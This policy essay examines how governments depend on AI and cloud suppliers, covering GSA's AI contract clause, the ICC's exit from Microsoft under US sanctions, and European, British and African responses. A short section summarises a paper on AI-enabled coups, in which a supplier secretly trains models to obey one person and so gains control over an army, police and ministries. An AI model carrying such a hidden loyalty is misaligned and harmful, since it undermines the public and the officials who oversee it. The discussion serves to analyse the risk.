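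Many comments concerned open models. The June draft passed duties down the supply chain to a model's developer. Nvidia said that a developer who publishes a model may never deal with the government or see its data, so it couldn't carry out those duties, and agencies would lose access to the model. Palantir, which sells a platform on which agencies run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for how those models behave. Microsoft also objected to the draft's treatment of open and third-party models.

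Palantir and Nvidia both made arguments that served their own interests. Palantir wanted less liability, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. But Nvidia had a good practical point, and agencies that can use open models depend less on the companies that sell closed ones.

Palantir went furthest and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. It said that GSA had no authority to write a rule for the whole government and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) also mention that its members account for a significant percentage of sales through GSA contracts. That is a routine introduction, but it also reminds GSA how much it buys from those members.

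GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which let it apply the terms before formal rulemaking. The terms became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) sets out the changes, which can be compared with what people had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | What GSA did |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the clause | Palantir | Refused |
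| Place duties on whoever handles government data | Nvidia | Agreed |
| Make room for open models | Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir | Relaxed the foreign-control terms for fully open models, but not for those that publish only their weights |
| Remove the "unbiased AI principles" | Companies and civil liberties groups | Mostly agreed |
| Drop the seven-day deadline for reporting harmful changes to a model | Palantir | Refused |
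| Protect information about how agencies use AI | Jessica Tillipman | Adopted a definition close to hers |

GSA also made some terms tougher. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier fixed a problem, but the final version allows suspension "at any time". GSA replaced the exemption for word processors with terms that expressly cover AI in document and productivity tools, which would seem to include Microsoft's Copilot. Where the clause conflicts with a company's terms of service, the clause prevails, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

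### Dependence or ordinary consultation

Between March and October, GSA changed the clause to be closer to what suppliers wanted. If it did so because agencies couldn't do without the companies, the case would support the claim that dependence changes government decisions. But if the reason was that the companies had pointed out real problems, this was ordinary consultation, which governments carry out with suppliers of all kinds of goods.

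The best evidence of leverage comes from a public meeting on 14 July, reported in FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026). Menaka Kalaskar, Palantir's head of legal and contracting for US government work, said that if the major developers rejected GSA's terms, agencies would "have to turn to non-GSA vehicles" for the most advanced AI. She was warning GSA that agencies needed the models more than they needed GSA. She was probably right that they could buy elsewhere, since the Pentagon had made its own agreements with AI companies. But she was warning only that GSA's contracts would lose business, and FedScoop did not report anyone at the meeting threatening to stop selling to the government.

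The pattern of concessions fits consultation better than capture. Palantir gave the most explicit warning, yet GSA refused its main request. Nvidia got much of what it wanted, but it had a strong argument, and agencies seldom buy chips from it directly. GSA also listened to people who were not suppliers. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two civil liberties groups, had joined a letter against the unbiased AI principles, which GSA removed from most of the clause. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman greeted the removal with "Hallelujah". GSA also extended the terms to office software and claimed the right to suspend a model at any time, which an agency giving in to indispensable suppliers would have had little reason to do.

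GSA's change to the licence is harder to explain. The right to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" was the most valuable one in the March draft, and GSA dropped it after the first round of industry feedback. At the time, the Pentagon was insisting on much the same wording and punishing a company that had refused it. GSA may have feared that developers would refuse to sell on those terms. It may also have concluded that a department buying a chatbot to summarise documents doesn't need the right to use it for anything lawful. If dependence were the main reason for conceding, the Pentagon should have conceded first, because it had Claude in its classified systems and needed months to remove it.

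Public comments also don't show what companies said in private. GSA was writing the clause while it negotiated new prices with OpenAI and Anthropic, and each could have influenced the other. To find out, researchers would need GSA's internal reasons for each change and records of its meetings with suppliers. They could also check whether GSA makes similar concessions when it writes terms for products with dozens of interchangeable sellers.

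On the available evidence, suppliers shifted a public decision in their favour, but dependence was probably not the main reason. Some of the changes also seem to benefit the public. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a change that makes a rule work better isn't capture, even if a company asked for it.

### A government stake in OpenAI

News outlets reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a stake in the company. Such a stake would create a different problem from lobbying, because the government would profit from favouring one of its suppliers.

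Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI. A safety rule that reduced the company's value by $20 billion would cost the Treasury $1 billion on paper. A large contract would raise the value of the government's shares if it went to OpenAI, but not if it went to Google. If officials excluded a rival from federal contracts, as they did with Anthropic, the rival could argue that they had done so to protect the government's investment, which would make even a fair decision harder to defend.

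There are arguments on the other side. The public would share in the profits of a technology that public research helped to create, and a voting shareholder might be able to restrain the company. Governments already collect more tax when large companies succeed, and this doesn't usually stop them from regulating. A billion dollars is also a very small part of the federal budget, and the officials who write the rules would receive none of it.

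Officials who personally own shares have a more direct conflict of interest. In their articles, Birhane and colleagues found four cases of officials in the United States and Britain who held a stake in a company while in office. A government stake would avoid that problem, but it would leave fewer people in the executive branch with no interest in the outcome. An independent fund that held the shares without votes could reduce the conflict, but it would give up most of the influence over OpenAI that might have made the stake worth having.

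### Partners who also fight

Common Wealth describes the government as a "frenemy" of the technology companies because they increase each other's power in some periods and fight over it in others. The Pentagon helped to build the American computer industry during the Cold War, and in the mid-1960s the government paid for two-thirds of the research done by electrical equipment companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden included evidence that the government got help in return, with Google, Apple and Facebook providing data to the National Security Agency. The two sides have also fought, as in 1970, when IBM began selling its software separately from its hardware to avoid an antitrust lawsuit.

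This history makes capture harder to identify. If officials had their own reasons for wanting American companies to dominate AI, they might have chosen a policy that helps those companies even without any lobbying.

Common Wealth sees capture in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order mostly addressed harmful uses and did not make companies disclose their training data. Companies had lobbied for this approach, and the think tank says their influence can be "read between the lines". Stigler also inferred influence from the content of rules, but he could compare truck weight limits across many states, which isn't possible with a single executive order. The White House may have focused on uses because it saw the most immediate harm there.

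In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) also reject the idea of a simple contest between states and companies. They describe four kinds of action, because each side can either strengthen or weaken the other. Companies can lobby, threaten to move to another country or keep the workings of their models secret. Governments can impose fines, break up monopolies, restrict exports, require safety tests and limit access to chips or electricity.

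Much of this lists what each side could do, which is weak evidence of what either would be willing to do. Dependence can also deter a side from using its power, because doing so would harm itself. A government could cut off electricity to a cloud company's data centres, but if its tax system ran there, that would shut down too. A fine or a refusal to renew a contract would harm the government less, so it is a more believable threat. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic fell between these cases. It disrupted the Pentagon's own work for months, but not badly enough to make officials back down.

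### A single supplier and the seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much more extreme danger, though its argument is theoretical. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did most of their work, a small group that controlled the systems would need far less cooperation. If one company supplied the AI for an army, a police force and the main ministries, secretly training its models to obey one person could give that person some control over all these institutions at once.

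Using several suppliers would make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a government's AI, because a plotter would have to corrupt several companies' models. Testing each model before use would help only if the tests could detect such a loyalty. The plotter need not work for a supplier. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could try to use the government's own AI systems, and a model trained to refuse such orders might be an obstacle, much as a disobedient officer would be.

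## Governments that depend on foreign suppliers

When the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, it could ban the company under American law, and Congress could have settled the issue for every American developer through legislation. A British or Kenyan ministry that buys the same models has neither of these powers over its supplier, but the United States government has both.

The American government can use its power over suppliers in several ways. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. Sanctions make it a crime for American companies to serve a named person or organisation. Export controls limit what other countries can buy. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got access to advanced American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on working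 with China, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank.

A government that buys AI from a foreign company can pressure that company by taxing, fining or excluding the company's local business. But if the company's home government gives conflicting orders, the company has to weigh lost sales abroad against prosecution at home.

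### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is an international body that tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. It came to rely on Microsoft much as governments have. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court investigated the United States and Israel. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

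Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft had cancelled the address, according to court staff cited in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, an Associated Press report from May (Quell, 2025). Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked.

Microsoft (2025) replied that it and the court had stayed in contact during what it called the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The company's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to Politico, as Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reported.

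The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because court staff said that one man had lost his email, while Microsoft denied that the whole court had lost anything. The word "disconnection" does not specify who disconnected him. In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the disconnection had been "the ICC's decision", because a customer controls its own users' accounts (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When the MP Martin Wrigley suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward said "We did", and then repeated that the court could switch its users on and off.

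American law caused the account to be closed, whether Microsoft closed it to comply or the court did so itself, perhaps to avoid putting its whole contract at risk. The leverage belonged to the US government, which applied it through Microsoft. Nobody has suggested that the company wanted Khan gone or gained from it.

The damage is also in dispute. The Associated Press reported in a headline that the sanctions had halted the tribunal's work. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading who studies the prosecutor's use of technology, told Justice Info that uncertainty about the rules slowed the prosecutor's office in the first few months but the sanctions had not stopped its investigations.

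### How the court left Microsoft

Reuters reported that the International Criminal Court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. On 31 October 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. The change covered about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025).

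The International Criminal Court's word processing and email software is probably easier to replace than its evidence systems. The prosecutor's office stores and analyses evidence in RelativityOne, cloud software from a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. It keeps other evidence in eVault, made by a Boston company. Microsoft and Accenture helped build the infrastructure for both. The office also uses AI to sort the information that witnesses and charities send in. Herman von Hebel, the court's former registrar, recalls that nobody discussed suppliers' nationality when the court was planning its digital systems in the 2010s.

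By September 2026, the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to a Financial Times report cited in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also paid salaries months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. The Russian trade publication CNews reported in *Больше никакой Америки* (2026) that the court had decided to give up every IT system owned by a company under American jurisdiction.

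On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Lee and Quell (2026) report in *'Piece by piece'* that American companies have six months to end their business with the court, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us". On the same day, however, the Treasury issued a licence allowing certain dealings in telecommunications and enterprise software, which is reproduced in *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions law blog Mr. Sanctions. According to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Dutch newspaper found that American IT companies could therefore keep supplying and maintaining software for the court, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the licence's title is consistent with its account.

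The licence may prevent the court from suddenly losing its evidence systems. But the court still depends on the permission of a government that wants to dismantle it, and that government can withdraw the licence even though it has no end date.

The court had time to prepare because the first sanctions affected only individuals. Eleven months passed between the announcement of openDesk and the report that Microsoft's software was gone. If the United States had sanctioned the whole court in February 2025 with the same six months' notice and no licence, the notice would have expired in August, almost three months before the court announced a replacement. On that timetable, the court did depend on Microsoft. A year and a half later, it seems to have ended that particular dependence, though neither the cost nor the quality of the result is public.

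Choosing a European supplier did not fully protect the court from the sanctions. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September 2026, as CNews reported in *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). A Dutch company may need American software, banks or customers, so it also has reason to fear the sanctions. Changing office software also does not end the court's reliance on the dollar. The Hague Insider (2026) reports in *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* that in early November the Dutch government had only weeks to find a way to keep the court's international payments moving.

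The ICC is an extreme case because the American government regards it as an enemy. The court has few ways to retaliate, whereas Britain or Germany could respond to a similar order in ways that hurt the United States. The case is good evidence of what Washington can do through a supplier, but weaker evidence of what it would do to an ally.

### Britain's agreements and its new large suppliers

Britain spent the 2010s trying to reduce its dependence on large IT suppliers. Under a 2011 strategy, the Cabinet Office broke up big contracts as they expired and adopted a presumption against any IT deal over £100 million. It also opened an online marketplace where small firms could sell cloud services to the public sector. *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025) reports that small and medium-sized firms won 44% of spending through the G-Cloud framework in 2023–24, or £1.32 billion.

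Departments then had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves, without enough engineers, and moved much of their work onto a few very large clouds. "What we've done is trade one form of lock-in for another," said Chad Bond of Zaizi, a small technology firm. Bond sells to the government and wants it to buy more from firms like his, but he has a point. A small British firm's application may still run on Amazon's cloud. The reform did help at the application layer. The National Crime Agency moved from large consultancies to specialist firms, and development that used to take 8 to 16 months now takes two to three weeks.

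In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also signed memorandums of understanding with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services. Neither is legally binding. Google Cloud offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants. This could ease the skills shortage but might also leave many officials used to Google's products.

The two governments also announced a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. An industry witness told the Business and Trade Committee that there was "no deal as such", only a list of actions. The deal had been suspended by February 2026. Microsoft, which had announced about £23 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the visit, said it would continue regardless. These documents have therefore done little to tie Britain to American suppliers, and they give Britain nothing it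 could enforce if a supplier or its government changed its mind.

MPs had that possibility in mind because Trump had threatened in January to impose tariffs on eight NATO allies over Greenland. When the MP Charlie Maynard asked whether Britain should worry about how deeply Microsoft was embedded in its government, Milward said that the company's British infrastructure "is not on wheels". He later argued that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that buys one of its greatest exports. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, then asked who could be sure that the White House wouldn't suspend cloud services in future, and Milward pointed to the technical and legal protections Microsoft offers.

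The argument about exports is stronger than the argument that data centres can't be moved. The company that runs a data centre in London can stop providing the service even though the building stays where it is. According to Milward, customers can reach about 10,000 AI services through Microsoft's cloud, of which 1,800 are available from models based in the UK. A department that uses one of the others depends on a data centre abroad as well as on a foreign company.

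### The European Union's sovereignty measures

The EU is in a similar position, though its market is larger. In 2025 Synergy Research Group estimated that European companies had about 15% of the European cloud market, down from 29% in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had roughly 70%. Like the worldwide figures, these cover all customers, not just governments, but they suggest that many European buyers would struggle to find a local supplier of comparable size.

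The EU's measures so far work mostly through its own purchasing. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring cloud suppliers on, among other things, their exposure to foreign law, and attached it to a €180 million tender for its own cloud services. At national level, Germany has gone further by setting up ZenDiS to develop alternatives to American software. Its spokesman, Lutz Niemeyer, told DW that "all data stored in US databases is potentially at risk". ZenDiS has a product to promote, though a government-owned company has less to gain from exaggerating than a private one. (The EU also has rules to make switching clouds easier.)

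The EU has a blocking statute for sanctions, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign measures that the EU has listed. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called this the "nuclear option". If the EU used it for the ICC, a Dutch bank could be punished in Europe for dropping the court as a customer, but could still be punished in the United States for keeping it. As of October 2026, the Netherlands was still discussing with the Commission how to apply the statute quickly if necessary.

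Finnish researchers thought the October sanctions might finally persuade Europe to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026). One of them could not think of a clearer signal. But even the ICC, which was itself targeted in February 2025, took until the following autumn to change its office software.

### African states and South Africa's withdrawn policy

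Many African governments have less to bargain with and fewer data centres of their own. The Tony Blair Institute counts only 32 countries with data centres built for AI, which leaves about 160 relying on computers abroad. New capacity often comes as a package of finance, equipment and technical support from one foreign supplier. China sells complete systems cheaply, but these build Chinese technology and standards into a country's administration. Senegal, for example, opened a national data centre in 2021, with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, to bring government data home from servers abroad. The data is now held in Senegal, but the country needs Huawei to maintain the machines.

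American companies offer computing capacity on different terms. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion plan for Kenya in which G42 would lead construction of a data centre to run Microsoft's cloud. Kenya would get local capacity without paying for all of it, but the service would still belong to Microsoft.

Governments that depend on foreign suppliers for AI need good contracts, and Nathan-Ross Adams, who runs a technology law consultancy, sees a gap in South Africa's proposed rules for them. In 2026 the government withdrew its draft national AI policy because some of its references, apparently generated by AI, did not exist. Adams thinks the policy deserved to be withdrawn for other reasons. In *SA's withdrawn AI policy had a State Capture design flaw*, he objects that it didn't address where government AI systems come from or whether a few providers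 might monopolise critical functions. At the same time, the National Treasury was consulting on new procurement regulations, which contained nothing specific to AI. As Adams reads draft regulation 14, a department could award an AI contract to a single supplier without minimum terms on where data is held or whether the supplier must share its technology.

Adams links this to the state capture that Raymond Zondo's judicial commission investigated. The Gupta family needed allies on company boards and in public office, and nearly 97% of the R57 billion in tainted spending went through two state companies, Transnet and Eskom. Adams fears that whoever controlled a single AI supplier could gain leverage over the police, the tax service and the border authority at once. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar concern in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

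This is a reasonable warning about the future, but Adams gives no example of a South African agency in this position. The gap is also narrower than it sounds, because South Africa's constitution already requires public contracting to be fair, transparent and competitive, whether or not a policy mentions AI suppliers. The missing terms matter more, because a fair competition can still end in a contract that gives the state no right to its data.

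Adams's main remedy is to require several independent providers for critical functions. That was enough for the Pentagon, which could turn to OpenAI or Google when it lost Claude. But a South African ministry that split its work between Microsoft and Amazon would be protected against a price rise or a failure at either company, but not against an order from Washington, which could apply to both. To guard against that, it would need an alternative outside American control, such as an open-weight model on its own machines or a Chinese company, though the Chinese company could face orders from Beijing.

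### The case for managing dependence

The Tony Blair Institute argues that most countries should stop trying to end their dependence on other countries for AI. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. The remaining 10% is mostly in Europe, and even if the other countries pooled it, they would have less than a seventh of the American total. The supply chain also crosses borders, and Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so a country that trained its own model would still depend on foreign suppliers.

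On this view, sovereignty means having real choices rather than owning everything. A government can't maximise control over its systems, access to the best technology and consistency across its policies at the same time, so it has to decide which matters most at each layer of the supply chain. The institute recommends securing access to frontier models, adopting them quickly, insisting on systems that work together, and using smaller models where they are good enough. It wants domestic computing only for critical services such as health care and national security. It also suggests that countries gain leverage by becoming indispensable suppliers of something, such as energy or specialised data.

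Some of this advice suits companies that sell AI, including the cloud company Oracle, which has close ties to the institute. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in 2025 that Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, had given or pledged the institute more than £250 million. The funding is a reason to look harder at the recommendation to buy quickly, though it doesn't make the computing figures wrong. The paper also contains advice that Oracle might not have chosen, including a warning about products sold as "sovereign".

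The argument for domestic capacity is that a country could lose access to its foreign supplier. Even with excellent contracts and a thoughtful strategy, it would be in the same position as Khan if the supplier's government intervened, unless it had an alternative ready. Skills take years to build, so a government that waits for an emergency will be too late. Buying from local firms also gives them revenue and experience, which may be the only way for a weaker domestic supplier to become a good one.

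Being indispensable may help less than the institute hopes. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet the country still had to look for a way to keep the ICC's payments going. Stopping exports of those machines would hurt Dutch industry and much of the world, so the Dutch government can't easily threaten to do it on behalf of a court. The threat might be more believable if Washington tried to cut off the Dutch government itself.

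The Tony Blair Institute accepts that states need fallback capacity, and few defenders of domestic AI expect Senegal to train a rival to Claude, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They disagree about how much fallback is enough, and the answer probably differs by layer of technology. The ICC could replace its office software because free alternatives already existed. An open-weight model on a local server could likewise draft letters or summarise case files if a better foreign model became unavailable. No comparable fallback exists for advanced chips, although chips a country has already bought would keep working for years. A government that could run its important services on a weaker model would lose some quality in a crisis but keep the services, and it could go on buying the best foreign models until then.

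### Whether "sovereign" products reduce dependence

American cloud companies have responded to these worries with "sovereign" versions of their products. Some keep data in the customer's country, while others let a local company run the software under licence. The Tony Blair Institute writes that such arrangements can "simulate autonomy while deepening dependency". Whether that is fair depends on which risks the customer is worried about. The table shows how common safeguards would fare against an order to hand over data and an order to stop the service.

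| Safeguard | If the supplier's government demands data | If it orders the service to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the customer's country | Little help if an American company controls the data | Little help |
| Encryption with keys only the customer holds | Strong for stored data, weaker for data a model has to read | No help |
| Software that can run disconnected | Strong while disconnected | The service continues for a time, without updates |
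| Local company running foreign software under licence | Some help, depending on who can reach the data | The service continues until it needs updates or the licence ends |
| Supplier's promise to fight the order in court | May delay or prevent it | May delay or prevent it |
| Local company running open-source software | Strong | Strong, unless the local company also fears sanctions |

Microsoft offers several of these. Milward told MPs that Azure Local, a version of its cloud for a customer's own premises, can run disconnected for certain kinds of work, and that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". These commitments are useful, and a court case might have given Khan some extra months. But a company can't promise to win, and if it loses, it will obey the ruling. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under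 oath that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said it had never happened.

A product that can run for months without its maker reduces dependence, whatever the maker's nationality, because the customer has time to switch to another. Moving only the data centre leaves most of the dependence in place, and may increase it if a ministry decides that a "sovereign" product makes a second supplier unnecessary when it would otherwise have kept one. Of the safeguards in the table, only open-source software stops a supplier from raising its prices, because another company could take over the software.

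A government can't tell from the label which kind of product it has bought. A ministry could find out by disconnecting the system from the supplier's network for a few weeks, on a date it chose, and seeing what stopped working.

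## What reduces dependence and what it costs

A government that can't run an important service without one supplier has several remedies. Most reduce dependence by making the supplier faster or cheaper to replace. This also weakens the supplier's leverage, but it does little about lobbying.

### Several suppliers behind one interface

GAO reports that GSA runs the same tests on every developer's models on its USAi platform, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. GSA also pays by use instead of buying a licence for everyone, because it expects most employees to use the platform lightly. An agency that already knows how a rival model performs can refuse a price rise more easily and switch sooner if it has to. But it has to pay for the platform and for staff to keep testing.

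Using several clouds costs more. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), based on interviews at 24 federal agencies, concludes that a second cloud helps an agency avoid lock-in and reduces the effect of outages, but that the agency needs specialists in each cloud. Eleven of the agencies reported technical difficulties in using several vendors, such as getting the clouds to exchange data. Software "containers", which package a program so that it can run on different machines, help with some of these difficulties, but engineers still have to set up networks, storage and user permissions separately for each provider.

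GAO doesn't count an agency as having a multi-cloud system if its offices bought from different companies without coordinating. One office may then be stuck with Amazon and another with Microsoft, and neither can take over the other's work.

An agency that uses two AI models through one cloud still depends on a single cloud provider. If it reaches both Claude and Meta's Llama through Amazon, it can switch models after a dispute with either developer, but it loses access to both if Amazon's service fails.

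The Pentagon's demand for two sources doesn't rule out dependence on a single firm. On 7 November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced acquisition reforms under which contractors must "maintain at least two qualified sources for critical program content". *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) treats this as mandatory policy and quotes the aim of preventing "vendor lock-in situations". But the quoted wording doesn't specify which layer of the supply chain needs two sources. Palantir could offer models from both OpenAI and Google inside Maven, and the Pentagon would still have only one source for Maven itself.

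Nine months later the Pentagon issued a $244 million memo that bypassed the usual process for justifying a purchase from a single supplier. *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the memo also urged agencies to find ways to work with Palantir. The memo may not break the two-source rule, since a contractor can have two sources for its components even when it is the government's only contractor. But it suggests that the rule has not led the Pentagon to seek competition routinely. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI programmes that have a second source ready.

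### Contract rights to data, documentation and exit

The main American rule on leaving an AI supplier is memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB is the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Where applicable, agencies must put terms in their AI contracts that keep the cost of switching from becoming prohibitive. OMB's examples are:

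- help from the supplier in passing on its knowledge
- data and models in a form that the agency can move
- rights to code and models produced under the contract
- clear licensing and pricing

Agencies must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. They must be able to test a system regularly, using data the supplier can't see. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should immediately start work on transferring its data.

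The memo covers contracts whose tenders opened on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews them. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI used in national security systems, or common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors. These gaps are large, since they presumably include Maven and much of an ordinary office's dependence on Microsoft.

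M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era memo, and OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry added in July, describes it as current policy. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their own procedures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). It is less clear what agencies have done with the memo. Officials on one benefits project at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that the department's standard AI contract language was outdated and that they would welcome government-wide wording. Maven's managers still wanted more training after a two-day meeting about data rights with lawyers and contracting staff.

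OMB also suggests that agencies favour suppliers that avoid pricing practices such as tying one product to another and offering discounts that push an agency to concentrate its spending. Five months later GSA announced free Copilot for agencies that already held Microsoft's more expensive office licence, which looks a lot like what OMB had in mind. The suggestion isn't binding, and GSA evidently thought the saving was worth it.

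Memos bind only agencies, so any requirements on a supplier have to be in its contract. GSA's AI clause, mandatory in new GSA contracts since October 2026, adds some of these requirements, but it also limits the supplier's liability. Will reports that if the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier has to pay decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $10 million order, the supplier would pay at most $2.5 million, and the agency would pay any decommissioning costs above that.

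According to Holland & Knight (2026), the March draft of the clause would also have required a supplier to keep the old version of a model available for 30 days after releasing a major new version, and for 15 days after a minor one. An agency could have used that time to rerun its tests.

Some of the rights reformers want would be expensive. Bright and colleagues, two of whom work for the contractor GBL Systems, propose that any model trained on government data should give the government unlimited rights, including to its source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A small firm building a detector for one navy office might agree for a price, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to hand over a frontier model because an agency had adapted it with a few thousand documents.

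An agency can get some of the same protection by keeping its knowledge out of the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages in the agency's own files and gives them to the model with each question. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Singapore training agency that analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. The agency keeps its records in a private database, which would stay in place if it changed models.

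Bright and colleagues cite a survey of 114 cloud customers by Opara-Martins and colleagues (2016), which found that the best protection against lock-in was to combine contract terms with choosing suppliers that used standard formats. That is plausible, because a right to export data is worth little if no other product can read the file. But the survey predates today's AI models, and it recorded customers' opinions rather than what they later paid to leave.

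### The European limits on switching charges

The European Union has put some exit rights into law. Since 12 September 2025, the switching rules in its Data Act have applied to all cloud services, probably including AI models that a supplier hosts. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice and must then let the customer move within 30 days. If the supplier shows that this is technically impossible, it may take up to seven months. It must also give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

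Until 12 January 2027 a supplier may charge no more than its direct costs for the switch, and after that date it may charge nothing. Suppliers of basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on the new service. Software suppliers must provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

This removes only a small part of the cost of switching, since rewriting software usually costs far more than moving data. The Act's definition of switching charges also leaves out penalties for ending a contract early, so a ministry that signs for five years to get a discount may still have to pay to leave after two. The ban on charges exempts services built mostly to one customer's specifications, which governments often buy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the duties further for some custom services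 under older contracts.

The rules should help most with standard products. They cost taxpayers little directly, though suppliers may recover the lost charges by raising prices for all customers, including those who never switch. It is too early to know whether more customers will switch, because the full ban on charges has not yet begun.

### Engineers on the payroll

All these rights are useful only if someone exercises them. An in-house team can do that, and it also helps earlier than the other remedies, before a supplier has shaped the specification. *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, guidance from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that advises governments on procurement, says, "Don't outsource your product technology strategy to vendors!" It recommends training procurement staff and future users as well as technologists, and involving all of them before a tender begins.

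A team that can test products, maintain a common interface and run a migration might need ten engineers, which at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. That is a large expense for a town but a very small one for a department that spends billions on IT. Lacking technical staff can cause delays. GAO reported that officials who buy software to detect attacks on federal networks said a lack of data scientists and security experts had delayed their work.

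In-house teams create a smaller dependence, on a few key staff. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier model by months or even years. A benefits agency with only two engineers who understand its system faces a similar risk on a smaller scale. Its best protection is documentation that a new engineer could follow.

### Open-weight models on government machines

Grogan sees open-weight models as protection from withdrawal, but a government gets that protection only if it runs its copy on machines it controls. These need not be expensive. Eight high-end chips, enough to hold a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), would cost about $140,000 to run all year at $2 an hour each. Staff to secure and maintain the system would cost much more. Lu and colleagues add that a private installation is economical for heavy, steady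 use but wasteful for light use, because an agency pays for its chips even when they are idle, while a hosted service charges only for use.

Quality is the larger problem with open models. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that they had matched commercial ones for most tasks, but by December the best open models were some months behind. That lag matters little for summarising letters but could matter a great deal for finding software vulnerabilities before an adversary does.

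The leading open models come mostly from China, and many developers publish only the weights, so the foreign-control terms in GSA's clause still apply. The best fallback an American agency can use may therefore be further behind than a private company's.

### Whether to buy or build

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu et al.), written to help governments choose among these options, describes seven ways to obtain a large language model. The last column below adds what a government would still need from others.

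| Route | What the government gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per use through the supplier's service | Quick start, no hardware | The supplier, for everything |
| Private copy of a commercial model | A stable version in an approved cloud | The supplier, for new versions |
| Licensed commercial model, trained further on government data | Local knowledge | The supplier, for the underlying model |
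| Commercial model that looks up government files | Its own database | A supplier, though a replaceable one |
| Joint venture or "sovereign" cloud | Data and hardware at home | The partner's technology |
| Open model adapted by the government | Control of its own version | Someone to publish the next open model |
| Model trained from scratch | Control of data and training | Chips and scarce specialists |

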